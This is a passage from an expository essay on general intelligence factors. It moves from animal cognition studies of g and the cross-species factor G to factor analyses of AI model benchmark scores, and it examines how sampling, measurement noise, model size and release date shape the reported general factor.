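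### Why the results are unreliable

The choice of tasks can decide whether a study finds g. In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018), van Horik, Langley and colleagues hatched 200 pheasants, raised them under the same conditions and offered them nine tasks. Only 31 birds completed every trial. Parallel analysis found no factor stronger than would be expected by chance.

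They then analysed all 84 possible sets of six tasks. Fourteen gave a statistically significant factor that explained 29% to 36% of the variance, about the same as in studies that report g. Researchers who happened to use one of those sets could have reported a general factor in pheasants. The factors weren't very general, though, because several tasks contributed almost nothing and a test of self-control had a negative loading wherever it appeared.

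One problem was that the birds performed inconsistently across similar tasks. Scores on two colour-learning tasks correlated at −0.07, even though the tasks differed only in the colours used. Scores on two tasks that required the birds to reverse what they had learned correlated at 0.13. If scores on two versions of the same task barely correlate, a low correlation between different tasks is weak evidence about how the underlying abilities are related.

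Researchers measure such consistency with *repeatability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between individuals. Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues (2018), in *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, combined 44 datasets on 25 species and found average repeatabilities of only 0.15 to 0.28. Noise of this kind weakens correlations. If two tasks have repeatabilities R₁ and R₂, and the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other,

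observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

With a repeatability of 0.25 for both tasks, even two abilities that were perfectly correlated would produce scores that correlate at only 0.25.

Motivation can have the opposite effect. Most tasks offer food, so hungrier animals may try harder at all of them, which would create a positive manifold even if they were no cleverer. In marmosets and their relatives, females outperformed males at problem-solving, but the difference disappeared once researchers accounted for whether the males were paying attention. Some studies check for this. When Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022) tested 38 wild pied babblers for *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, they recorded body weight, foraging success and how quickly each bird approached a task. One factor explained 59.5% of the variance in three tasks. They warn that this factor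 could reflect associative learning, which may help with several of the tasks, and don't claim it is the same as human g. With only three tasks, the first factor would explain at least 33% of the variance even if the scores were unrelated.

Small samples add further error in both directions. With 22 animals, two unrelated tasks will often correlate at 0.2 or −0.2 by chance, and occasionally at 0.4. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.185 would take about 230 animals, and almost none of these studies had that many.

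*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 555 correlations between cognitive tasks. The average correlation was positive but low, with a confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.29. The researchers consider this fairly weak support for general intelligence in animals.

They also argue against reducing such data to components, because doing it badly can produce spurious results and hide real relationships. They recommend statistical models that estimate the correlations between tasks directly and can separate genetic from other influences. In a dataset that recorded how the animals were related, these models revealed genetic associations that a single component would have hidden.

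The formula for equal correlations supports their concern. If six tasks all correlate at 0.185, the first component explains 32% of the variance. Correlations that Poirier and colleagues describe as low would therefore produce the typical result for mice. Reporting only the first component makes these correlations sound stronger.

Abilities can be strongly related even when test scores correlate only weakly, because unreliable measurement lowers the correlation. If the repeatability of each task were 0.25, an observed correlation of 0.185 would imply a true one of 0.74. The true correlation could be much lower, since many test batteries combine many trials into each score, which probably makes the scores more repeatable. Lasting differences in motivation could also account for some of the correlation. The evidence is compatible with anything from a weak general factor to a strong one measured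 badly.

### Differences between species

The *cross-species factor*, G, is the same kind of statistical dimension computed from differences between species. Each row of the table is a species instead of an individual. If some species do better than others on all kinds of tasks, G will be strong.

Burkart and colleagues report several studies that found a general factor in primates. In 2006, Robert Deaner's group combined experiments on 24 groups of primates, covering nine kinds of problem, and found that great apes outperformed all the others. Simon Reader's group used reports of natural behaviour instead. Across 62 species, they found that a single factor explained 65% of the variance in how often researchers had reported innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extracting hidden food. A later analysis of largely the same reports gave about 62%. Deaner's and Reader's general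 factors correlate with brain size and with each other.

Banerjee and colleagues, who used the same statistical model as Deaner, describe Deaner's 85% as the share of pairwise comparisons that G predicted correctly, although it is often reported as the share of variance that G explains. Guessing would get 50% of the comparisons right. For individual tamarins, the figure equivalent to Deaner's 85% was 64.5%.

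Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that field observers of a large group watch more animals at once, so they will see more of every kind of behaviour. Leaf-eating primates also tend to live in smaller groups and use fewer tools than species with a more varied diet, so separate adaptations to diet and social life could produce correlations across species. The agreement between Reader's G and Deaner's is evidence that observation bias isn't the whole explanation, because Deaner's data came from experiments on captive animals. It doesn't rule out the effects of sharper vision or nimbler hands, which could help animals both in the wild and in captivity.

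#### The seven-primate study

Amici and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using individual results from comparable experiments. They analysed 99 animals from seven species on 17 tasks, which they divided into four domains: self-control, memory, tracking objects that had moved, and choosing which cloth or string would bring food within reach. Their model split the variation in performance into an overall species effect, an effect specific to each species in each domain, and error. The two species effects accounted for 17% each and error for 66%. When they added differences between individuals of the same species to the model, these explained less than 4%.

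Amici and colleagues found that orangutans were unusually good at self-control and spider monkeys at choosing the right cloth or string, and that the great apes did not outperform the monkeys overall. They conclude that primate minds are at least partly modular. Burkart and colleagues classify the study as inconsistent with G.

Those percentages are closer to the other results than this suggests. If we ignore error, half of the variation between species in each domain comes from the overall effect, so species' levels in any two domains correlate at 0.5. With four domains, the first component would then explain 62.5% of the variance, about what the studies of natural behaviour found. The same figures can therefore fit both a partly modular mind and a fairly strong G. The estimates are imprecise, though, because there were only seven species, and different researchers often tested different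 species or domains.

#### Why g and G can differ

A strong G across species doesn't imply a g within any of them. Suppose three species average 10, 20 and 30 points on both of two tasks. Within each species, individuals that do slightly better on one task do slightly worse on the other. The species averages on the two tasks then correlate perfectly, even though individual scores within each species correlate negatively.

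Conversely, every species could have a g while the species differ mainly in specialised skills. Burkart and colleagues suggest that such skills may make G hard to detect when the species in a study have similar overall ability, as several did in the seven-primate study.

The two factors may also have different causes, since brain size varies far more between primate species than within one. A sample that runs from lemurs to great apes will usually give a stronger factor than a sample of close relatives. Averaging over many individuals also removes noise, so a G that explains 65% of the variance isn't necessarily stronger than a g that explains 35%.

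### Specialised skills from general learning

Burkart and colleagues think the evidence fits a mixture of general ability and modules better than modules alone. Their most useful idea is that a skill can look like a module without having evolved as one.

A *primary module* is an evolved specialisation. Young cats, for example, respond to small moving objects with hunting behaviour, and the response appears in every normal member of the species. A *secondary module* is a skill that an individual learns, often with effort, and practises until it becomes automatic. People who have learned algebra can solve a familiar kind of equation quickly and with little thought. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities don't.

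Speed and automaticity therefore can't show whether a module is primary or secondary. Burkart and colleagues recommend looking at how a skill develops and whether it varies between populations. The strongest test is to raise young animals with a different species or population. If they acquire the skills of their foster group, those skills must be learned.

This idea also changes what an uneven profile means. For example, four animals might each have 100 hours to learn two skills. Two gain one unit of skill per hour and the other two gain two units, whichever skill they practise. Each animal spends 75 hours on one skill and 25 on the other.

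| Animal | Units learned per hour | Tool use | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 75 | 25 |
| B | 1 | 25 | 75 |
| C | 2 | 150 | 50 |
| D | 2 | 50 | 150 |

The two skills correlate at −0.43, although a single general ability to learn produced both. If all four animals had divided their time equally, the correlation would be 1. A test battery given to animals with different experiences can therefore fail to detect a general ability, which is why Burkart and colleagues advise against including tool use. Laboratory mice have nearly identical upbringings, which may be one reason their results are more consistent.

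However, a profile that varies with experience is evidence of learning, but not necessarily of general learning. An animal could have one mechanism for learning about places and another for learning about companions. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued that most modules are specialised learning systems. To show that the learning is general, researchers would also have to find that animals that learn one kind of thing quickly learn other kinds quickly when given the same opportunities.

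### The objections and the reply

In commentaries published with the article, several researchers question whether a factor is evidence of a general ability. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch predict that most species will show g whether or not they have general intelligence. Random changes to a complex system usually make it work worse, so a mutation that affects several abilities will tend to harm them all. Individuals with more harmful mutations will then do somewhat worse on everything. If this mutation burden accounted for a fifth of the variance in each of several otherwise unrelated modules, they would correlate at 0.2, slightly more than the average correlation Poirier and colleagues found.

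Some evidence from people supports this. People who inherit more identical stretches of DNA from both parents, which exposes the effects of harmful mutations, tend to score lower on cognitive tests. Ruben Arslan and colleagues note in another commentary that the explanation also predicts correlations between cognitive ability and traits such as health and height. In the study of 43 mice, the general factor was unrelated to physical characteristics, which counts against the explanation, but a sample of that size would often miss a correlation below about 0.3.

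Arden and Zietsch say that harmful mutations could not explain G, though species differences in brain size or the condition of nerve tissue might affect many separate abilities at once. Franck Ramus makes a similar argument at both levels in a commentary. Modules share genes, cell types and chemical signals, so a change in one of these will often affect several modules. This answers Burkart and colleagues' claim that G is hard to explain if modules evolve independently, because modules made from the same parts wouldn't be fully independent.

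Shuker and colleagues go further and argue that correlations reveal very little, or possibly nothing, about how minds work. They say that researchers can't define general intelligence meaningfully without the correlations they offer as evidence for it. They also ask what makes two tasks belong to different domains. Finding hidden food and using tools may draw on the same specialised process, in which case a correlation between them isn't evidence of a general ability. Shuker and colleagues would define a domain by the evolutionary pressure that shaped it.

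In their reply, Burkart and colleagues agree that finding a factor is only a first step. They note that "domain" can mean either a mental ability, such as memory, or a situation in which an animal uses it, such as finding food or dealing with rivals. They prefer to keep both meanings and ask when an ability that evolved for one situation becomes useful in others. They also argue that the alternative theories still involve some domain-general ability, even if it emerges only from separate processes.

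This last point works for process overlap theory, in which many tests share the same executive processes. It is less convincing for mutualism, where the general factor summarises abilities that have helped each other grow. It doesn't work for harmful mutations, because modules damaged by the same mutations needn't share any ability.

Burkart and colleagues propose checking what g and G measure by testing whether they correlate with self-control, working memory or brain size. Some of these correlations are strong. Self-control, measured separately, accounts for about 66% of the variance in Deaner's G across the primate species with both measures. But a widespread biological difference could affect self-control along with everything else, so these checks have the same weakness as the original correlations. Measuring self-control separately still answers part of the complaint about circular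 definitions.

### What correlations can't settle

The two predictions at the start of the dispute depended on unstated assumptions. A modular mind should produce uncorrelated scores only if nothing affects several modules at once, and a general ability should produce correlated scores only if individuals have had similar opportunities to learn. Without those assumptions, a positive manifold can come from a modular mind and an uneven profile from a general learner. Banerjee and colleagues accept the first possibility even though they found g in tamarins, because how a mind is organised and how individuals differ in performance are separate questions.

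Experiments can test the assumptions, as the mouse study that trained working memory did. Burkart and colleagues suggest a further test in which animals learn to solve a problem in one domain and then face a related problem in another. Researchers can ask whether a food-storing bird's excellent memory also helps with tasks unrelated to storing. According to Burkart and colleagues, studies of different species have found that abilities sometimes carry over to new situations, sometimes do so partly and sometimes don't at all.

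## Factor analyses of AI models

When AI models are the individuals and benchmarks are the tests, the dominant dimension is called the *model general factor*. Evaluators avoid some of the problems that weaken the animal studies, because they can give hundreds of models thousands of questions each, and models don't get hungry or tired. But models aren't a random sample from a population, because developers build each one to outdo earlier models and often start from one of them.

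### The first studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first analysis of this kind, covering 29 language models and 27 tasks. Correlations between scores on different tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. Three factors together explained 82% of the variance: reasoning, comprehension (such as answering questions about a passage) and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The sample was small and the three-factor model fitted it poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 0.95 is the usual standard. A second method, better suited to small samples, gave nearly the same three factors.

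The three factors do not rule out a general one, because they were positively correlated, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 for language modelling and reasoning. The same scores fit both three related abilities and a strong first component. With an average correlation of 0.56 across 27 tasks, the first component must explain at least about 58% of the variance, even if the correlations are unequal. Weighting all tasks equally would explain that much, and the first component uses the weights that explain the most.

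In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models' scores on 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 entries on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed apparent near-copies. All correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, alongside one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. A factor model with four narrower abilities, borrowed from research on people, did not work.

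The 66% comes from a factor model, which assigns some of the shared variance to the narrower factor and leaves out the variance specific to each test. The first principal component of the same data would explain at least 75%, so it matters which figure a later study uses for comparison.

The choice of tests probably strengthened the factor. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. None tested spatial ability. Three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so each added little information beyond the others.

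Test reliability also contributed to the gap. The models' tests had a median reliability of 0.97, whereas Ilić and Gignac think 0.75 to 0.80 is realistic for tests given to people. Correcting both averages for noise, with the formula used earlier for animal tests, gives about 0.6 for people and 0.75 for models, which narrows the gap by nearly half.

### Stronger correlations than in people

More recent data show the same pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance and had loadings from 0.77 to 0.94. Loadings were high even for two tests of *agents*, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They were 0.83 for Terminal Bench, where a model types commands into a computer, and 0.82 for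 τ-Bench, where it handles customer requests. Multiplying the loadings in pairs implies an average correlation of about 0.75 between benchmarks.

The research group Epoch AI compares benchmarks using rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models, because scores flatten out as they approach 100%. The median correlation is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. These figures depend heavily on which models were tested on both benchmarks, and some pairs share only five models. Epoch AI points out that a benchmark with results from 2019 to 2025 will correlate strongly with almost any other, because models released years apart rank the same way on nearly every test.

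Scores correlate more strongly across AI models than abilities do across humans. AI systems are uneven because their profile of strengths and weaknesses, which models largely share, differs from the human one, not because they lack a general factor.

Relative to the spread of scores in their own population, AI models have flatter capability profiles than people. If two tests correlate at r, and each has a standard deviation of 1 across the population, the difference between one individual's two scores has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)). This is 1.0 for people, with r at 0.5, and 0.7 for models, with r at 0.75.

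An AI model can score above the human average on the text version of a test and well below it on the image version. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 a set of puzzles in which the test-taker completes a three-by-three pattern. In the text version, people averaged 43% to 44%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 54% or 61%, depending on the answer format. In the image version, people averaged 81% and GPT-5 scored 28%, where guessing would give 12.5%. The best model on images, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 49%.

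The image puzzles may also lie outside the general factor, because scores on them correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. But with ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the correlation is weak evidence either way.

### Has the factor weakened?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI models peaked around 2023 and then declined. His table covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but more than half of its cells are empty. Much of the analysis uses the 22 models with scores on four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Nineteen of these models also have scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

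#### Effective dimensionality

Besides the share of variance that the first component explains, Krakauer uses *effective dimensionality*, which estimates how many dimensions the scores really occupy:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_K)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_K²)

Here λ₁ to λ_K are the eigenvalues, the variances of the K components. d is 1 if the first component has all the variance and K if all the components have the same variance. On the five benchmarks, the first eigenvalue is 4.50 out of a total of 5, and d is 1.23.

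The formula has a simpler form for rescaled scores. The eigenvalues then add up to K, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries in the correlation table, including the K ones on its diagonal. Substituting these gives

d = K / (1 + (K − 1) × average squared correlation)

Effective dimensionality summarises the size of the correlations between tests, but it also depends on the number of tests. If five tests all correlate at 0.5, their effective dimensionality is 2.5, and if they all correlate at 0.75, it is 1.5. For twenty tests that all correlate at 0.5, it is 3.5.

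Krakauer reports that d rose from 1.3 to 1.9 on the five benchmarks with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These values can't be right for the full set of nineteen models. By definition, d can't exceed 1 divided by the square of the first component's share. He puts that share at 90%, so d can be at most 1.23, which is the value he gives elsewhere for the same models.

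#### The fall from 92% to 64%

The main evidence for a decline comes from splitting the 22 models into four periods and analysing each period separately, using the four benchmarks that have scores for all the models.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
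| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall to 64% is based on four models. If four test-takers took four unrelated tests, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average by chance, so 64% is little evidence either way. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for parallel analysis. Even with the seven models of the previous period, the first component had to explain 64% of the variance to count as stronger than chance.

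The drop from 92% to 80% is based on more data, but still not much. With seven models, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.96. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers beginning to specialise and argues that release dates can't explain it because each period is short.

A narrower range of overall ability would have the same effect. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's overall level, with variance v, and a part specific to the test, with variance u. Two tests then correlate at v/(v + u). If v is 9 and u is 1, the correlation is 0.90. If the standard deviation of overall ability then falls by 45%, v falls to about 2.7 and the correlation falls to 0.73, even though no model has become more specialised. Scores on these benchmarks were approaching their maximum at the time, which left less room for strong models to differ.

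When Krakauer instead pools the models and adds them in order of release, the first component's share of the variance on the four benchmarks stays above 90% and ends at 93%. He objects to relying on this figure because the early models were poor at everything and the later ones good at everything, which raises the correlations. The objection is fair, but the first component on the five benchmarks still explained 77% of the variance after he removed the effect of release date. Parallel analysis also kept exactly one factor in every sample large enough to test. The factor may have weakened somewhat in 2024, but these data don't show that it split into several factors.

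Krakauer considers a change in the direction of the first component more important than the decline. Adding DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, to the analysis of five benchmarks rotated the component's weights by 6.4 degrees. The cosine of that angle is 0.994, so the old and new weights are nearly identical. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample rotates them by 5.6 degrees, which suggests that the change reflects one unusual model.

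### Are there trade-offs beneath the factor?

Krakauer also claims that the factor hides trade-offs between abilities. He removed the first component from the five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24.

Simple arithmetic forces the average to be about that size. Equal weights on five tests would each be 0.447, and the actual weights lie between 0.44 and 0.46. Removing such a component is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average from its rescaled scores. What remains must then add up to zero for every model, so the sum has no variance. If the K remaining scores have equal variance v and an average correlation r,

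0 = Kv + K(K − 1)vr, which gives r = −1/(K − 1)

Krakauer says that if a single factor explained the scores, removing it would leave correlations near zero. That would be true if he could subtract the factor itself, but a component calculated from the scores also removes part of what is specific to each test. This makes the remaining correlations negative. With five tests, the expected value is −0.25, and with two it is always −1, whatever the models can do.

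He also argues that the trade-offs are real because they persist. On four benchmarks, four of the six pairs kept the same sign from the second period to the third, and all four were negative. But with four tests, the average correlation is forced to be −0.33 in each period, so most pairs should be negative both times even without real trade-offs.

After the first component was removed, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at +0.59 and GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. This suggests two clusters, one of difficult reasoning and one of more routine execution. But the pattern lies within the 10% of the variance that the first component doesn't explain, and parallel analysis can't distinguish a second factor from chance. A negative correlation here means that models that do better on one test than their overall level predicts tend to do worse than predicted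 on the other, not that they got worse.

Controlling each pair of tests for performance on all the others avoids the forced negative average. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this for 45 models that process both images and text. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.09.

A single factor would leave that small positive correlation. If all tests correlate with each other at r, controlling for the average of m other tests leaves a correlation of r/(1 + mr) between any two. With 13 tasks, each pair has 11 others, so for r = 0.66 the expected value is 0.66/8.26, or 0.08. Closely related tasks still correlated at 0.38, which is evidence of narrower shared skills, but on average the tasks showed no trade-off.

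Researchers do find trade-offs when they look at a specific change to a model. In the data from Burnell and colleagues, *instruction tuning* (extra training to follow a user's instructions) correlated at +0.44 with reasoning and −0.50 with language modelling. The negative correlation makes sense because the extra training moves a model away from simply predicting text.

However, the scores for individual models look less like a trade-off between abilities. The tuned versions of three smaller GPT-3 models were worse at language modelling than the originals and about the same at reasoning. Two tuned models of the largest size were far better at reasoning than the original and slightly better at language modelling.

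In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. Their preferred statistical model had a strong general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Models tuned to follow instructions scored higher on the instruction-following factor, lower on the factor for reasoning about short stories, and slightly lower on the general factor. The gain was very consistent, but the loss was much less so. The models also differed in other ways, so an experiment would need to tune the same model in several ways and test each version.

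### Agent, vision and robotics tests

The early studies used mostly written questions with short answers, so the strong factor they found might not extend to other kinds of task. Several studies from 2026 test this. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) combines academic benchmarks with four that imitate paid professional work or require several steps with software tools. *Messier* (2026) covers only agents, in five areas: programming, research and reasoning, office workflows, operating a graphical interface, and calling software functions. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers six domains of creativity.

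| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 79.4% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 domains | at most 0.78 | 81.5% |
| *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding* | 45 | 13 | 0.66 | at least 69% |
| *Messier* | 55 | 5 areas | at most 0.44 | 54.8% |

The limits in the table follow from the minimum size of the first component. Zhu's average is a rank correlation.

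Adding agent benchmarks to academic ones barely weakens the factor. In Zhu's data, the work-related benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other, and parallel analysis kept one factor. But the agent areas in *Messier* correlate with one another no more strongly than human abilities do. An agent's score depends partly on the software around the model, and *Messier* uses the best result available for each model on each benchmark, so the software can vary from one score to the next. This variation may lower the correlations even if the models' own abilities are closely related.

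Even when an analysis retains only one factor, the others may help predict scores. Zhu predicted models' scores on one benchmark at a time from their scores on the other eleven. For the four work-related benchmarks, using three factors instead of one reduced the squared error by about 4% of the variance in scores. This improvement appeared with linear prediction methods, but three factors did worse than one with methods based on decision trees. The improvement also appeared on the other eight benchmarks, so the extra factors weren't specific to paid work. Parallel analysis may have missed them because the first factor was so large.

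Different rules for deciding how many factors to keep also explain some other disagreements. According to Zhu, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. It used the older, more lenient rule of keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1, together with a target for the total variance explained.

Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had been tested on it. *DatBench* (2026) covers 26 vision-language models and reports correlations of 0.90 between reading charts and answering general questions about images, and 0.76 between those general questions and mathematics. It also reports that models strong in general reasoning are often weaker on specialised visual tasks. The high correlations may exaggerate how closely vision and reasoning are related, because models can answer some of the visual questions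 from the text alone, so the visual tests partly measure language ability too.

There is less research on robotics. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) analyses 12 benchmarks meant to test understanding of the physical world, and attributes roughly half of the agreement between them to general capability. Two of them, one on spatial reasoning in video and one on comparing several images, had a correlation of 0.002, so at least one pair shows no sign of a positive manifold. Both consist of questions about images or video, so a model can do well on them without controlling a robot. A factor analysis of physical skill would require results from many robot systems on the same tasks.

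### Are models more like individuals or species?

Factor analysis treats each row of data as independent, but many AI models are closely related. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the public leaderboard they studied are modified copies or blends of a few base models. They warn that treating these entries as independent makes results look more precise than they are and lets the largest model families determine the factor structure. Zhu's 96 rows represent fewer than 96 separately trained models, because the same model can appear several times with different settings for how much it reasons. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere.

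Suppose a sample consists of fifty slightly altered copies of each of two base models, one of which is better at both of two tests. Across the hundred rows, the two tests' scores will have a correlation close to 1. But the sample contains only two independent models, and with only two models, scores on any two tests correlate at exactly 1 or −1 if the models differ on both.

Near-copies don't seem to account for the main result. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results whether they kept 2,415, 1,599 or 591 models. But their filter relied partly on names and sizes, so models with different names could still share a base model or much of their training data.

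Biologists who compare species have the same problem, because related species inherit traits from a common ancestor. They can correct for this shared ancestry with a family tree. A tree works less well for AI models, because developers merge models from different branches and competing companies train on much of the same text.

The model general factor resembles the cross-species factor, G, more than human g in two other ways. Models differ enormously in size, as primate brains do. Averaging a benchmark score over many questions also removes noise, as averaging over the members of a species does. In reports of primates' natural behaviour, a single factor explained 62–65% of the variance, which may therefore be a better comparison for the models' 75% than the 40–60% usual in people. However, species adapt to different ways of life, whereas developers try to improve their models on many of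 the same benchmarks.

The smaller factors also depend on which models are sampled. *BenchScope* (2026) analyses the individual tasks within BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and finds that the second component separates models specialised for code from general-purpose ones. A sample without the specialised models might not show this component.

Training one design many times from different random starting points, then correlating scores across the copies, would give a closer counterpart to human g. As with G and g, a strong factor across released models doesn't imply that there would be one across these copies.

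## Why AI models' scores rise and fall together

A strong model general factor means that some models beat others on nearly every benchmark. This pattern could come from differences in the models' size, age, training data or development spending, or from how researchers choose which models and benchmarks to compare. Statistical controls can remove some of these influences, but researchers have to train a model on one ability and test it on another to find out whether improving the first improves the second.

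### Weak and strong models in one sample

If a psychologist gave vocabulary and jigsaw tests to a mixed group of toddlers and adults, the scores would correlate strongly even if the two skills were unrelated within each age group. Suppose that half the sample is weak and half is strong. Within each half, the two tests are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, but the strong half averages d points higher on both. Pooling the halves adds d²/4 to each test's variance and creates a covariance of the same size, so the correlation is

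d² / (4 + d²)

With a difference of two points it is 0.5, and with four points it is 0.8.

Samples of AI models often include both weak and strong models. The correlation between scores on two tests is real, because the strong models are better at both, but it depends on how wide a range of models the researcher includes.

The choice of benchmarks can further strengthen the correlation between scores. Researchers tend to drop tests that all recent models pass or that all of them fail. The remaining tests separate weak models from strong ones, and scores on such tests will usually correlate in a mixed sample of models.

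### Model size

A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, the values that training sets. Kearns (2025) examined how far size explains the general factor in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The data covered 4,395 openly available models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 multiple-choice tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, making logical deductions and tracking objects as people swap them. Rank correlations between tasks averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93.

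Kearns predicted each score from the logarithm of the model's size, subtracted the prediction and correlated what was left. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 (62% of the total variance) to 9.34 (49%).

Size matters more than this modest fall suggests. If two tests correlate with each other at r and each correlates with a third variable at s, controlling for that variable leaves a correlation of

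(r − s²) / (1 − s²)

A fall from 0.64 to 0.48 implies an s² of about 0.31, so size accounts for nearly half of the original correlation between two typical tasks. The correlation stays fairly high because controlling for size also removes 31% of each task's variance, so what the tasks still share is measured against a smaller total. Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of scale, since two models of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of text.

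#### The structured capabilities model

Kearns then built size into a factor model. The *structured capabilities model* has two steps:

ability = w × log(size) + a remainder specific to the model

score = the sum of each loading × ability + a remainder specific to the task

Each ability has its own number w, which is how strongly size affects that ability. An ordinary factor model contains only the second step.

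An ordinary five-factor model put 72% of the shared variance into one factor and 16% into the next. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor found in earlier studies is best explained as a stand-in for model size.

The thesis's comparisons don't support that conclusion. The structured model also used a logistic transformation, which stretches differences near the top and bottom of the scale. Ignoring guessing, a rise from 90% to 95% then counts almost four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. When Kearns applied the transformation without the size term, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore split the dominant factor, and adding the size term changed almost nothing.

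The split into three factors doesn't rule out a general factor either. Model size explained 38%, 55% and 42% of their variance, which would be enough by itself to make them correlate at 0.4 to 0.5.

Adding AI models' size to the statistical model improved two measures that balance fit against complexity, as we would expect if size helps to predict scores. But it slightly worsened the measures of how closely the statistical model reproduced the data.

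Kearns also tested prediction by withholding one task at a time. Each test estimated the AI models' abilities from the other 18 tasks, used the weakest 80% of models to relate those abilities to scores on the withheld task, and then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components. It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the difference came from a single task.

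Predicting scores from size alone gave an error of 3.56, roughly three times the structured model's. A model's scores on other tasks therefore contain a lot of information that its size doesn't, so the general factor can't be only a measure of size.

### Release date

To remove the general advantage of newer models, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. Release date explained between 47% (on school arithmetic) and 72% (on graduate-level science) of the variance in the 19 models' scores.

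Removing the time trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71. Krakauer compares this with 0.82 before the correction, but that average comes from a wider set of benchmarks. For these five, a 90% share implies an average of about 0.87 before the correction.

The two percentages are shares of different totals. By the partial correlation formula, a fall in correlation from 0.87 to 0.71 means that date explains about 56% of the variance on a typical benchmark. The 77% is a share of the remaining 44%, or about a third of the original variance. Most of the original factor therefore reflects the difference between older and newer models, but models still differ mainly along one dimension after controlling for date.

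Release date is a proxy for several causes, since newer models tend to be larger and to have better training data and methods. Controlling for date removes part of the combined effect of these causes. Neither Krakauer nor Kearns controlled for date and size at once.

### Shared data and developers' priorities

Krakauer also suggests that models' scores may correlate because their developers train them on much of the same internet text. Differences in the amount or quality of that text can explain why one model scores higher than another, though the text they all share can't. Internet text mixes mathematics, code and history, so a developer who collects more of it or cleans it better will probably raise a model's scores in all three. This explanation resembles Thomson's sampling theory, with pieces of training data in place of mental elements.

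Developers may also work on many abilities separately. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so the only thing a developer can do is improve that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes completely separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything.

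Benchmark scores can rise together because one ability determines them all, or because developers with larger budgets spend more on several separate abilities. Suppose three developers have budgets of 2, 4 and 6 units. If coding and vision are separate abilities, each developer spends half its budget on each, and every unit adds one point, the models score 1, 2 and 3 on both benchmarks, so the correlation is 1. If one ability determines both scores and each developer spends its whole budget on that ability, the results could be identical. The difference would appear only if a developer spent everything on coding. The vision score would then improve only if it depended on the same ability as coding.

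AI systems have shown both narrow and broad capabilities. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played at a superhuman level but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict internet text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

#### The "Claudiness" component

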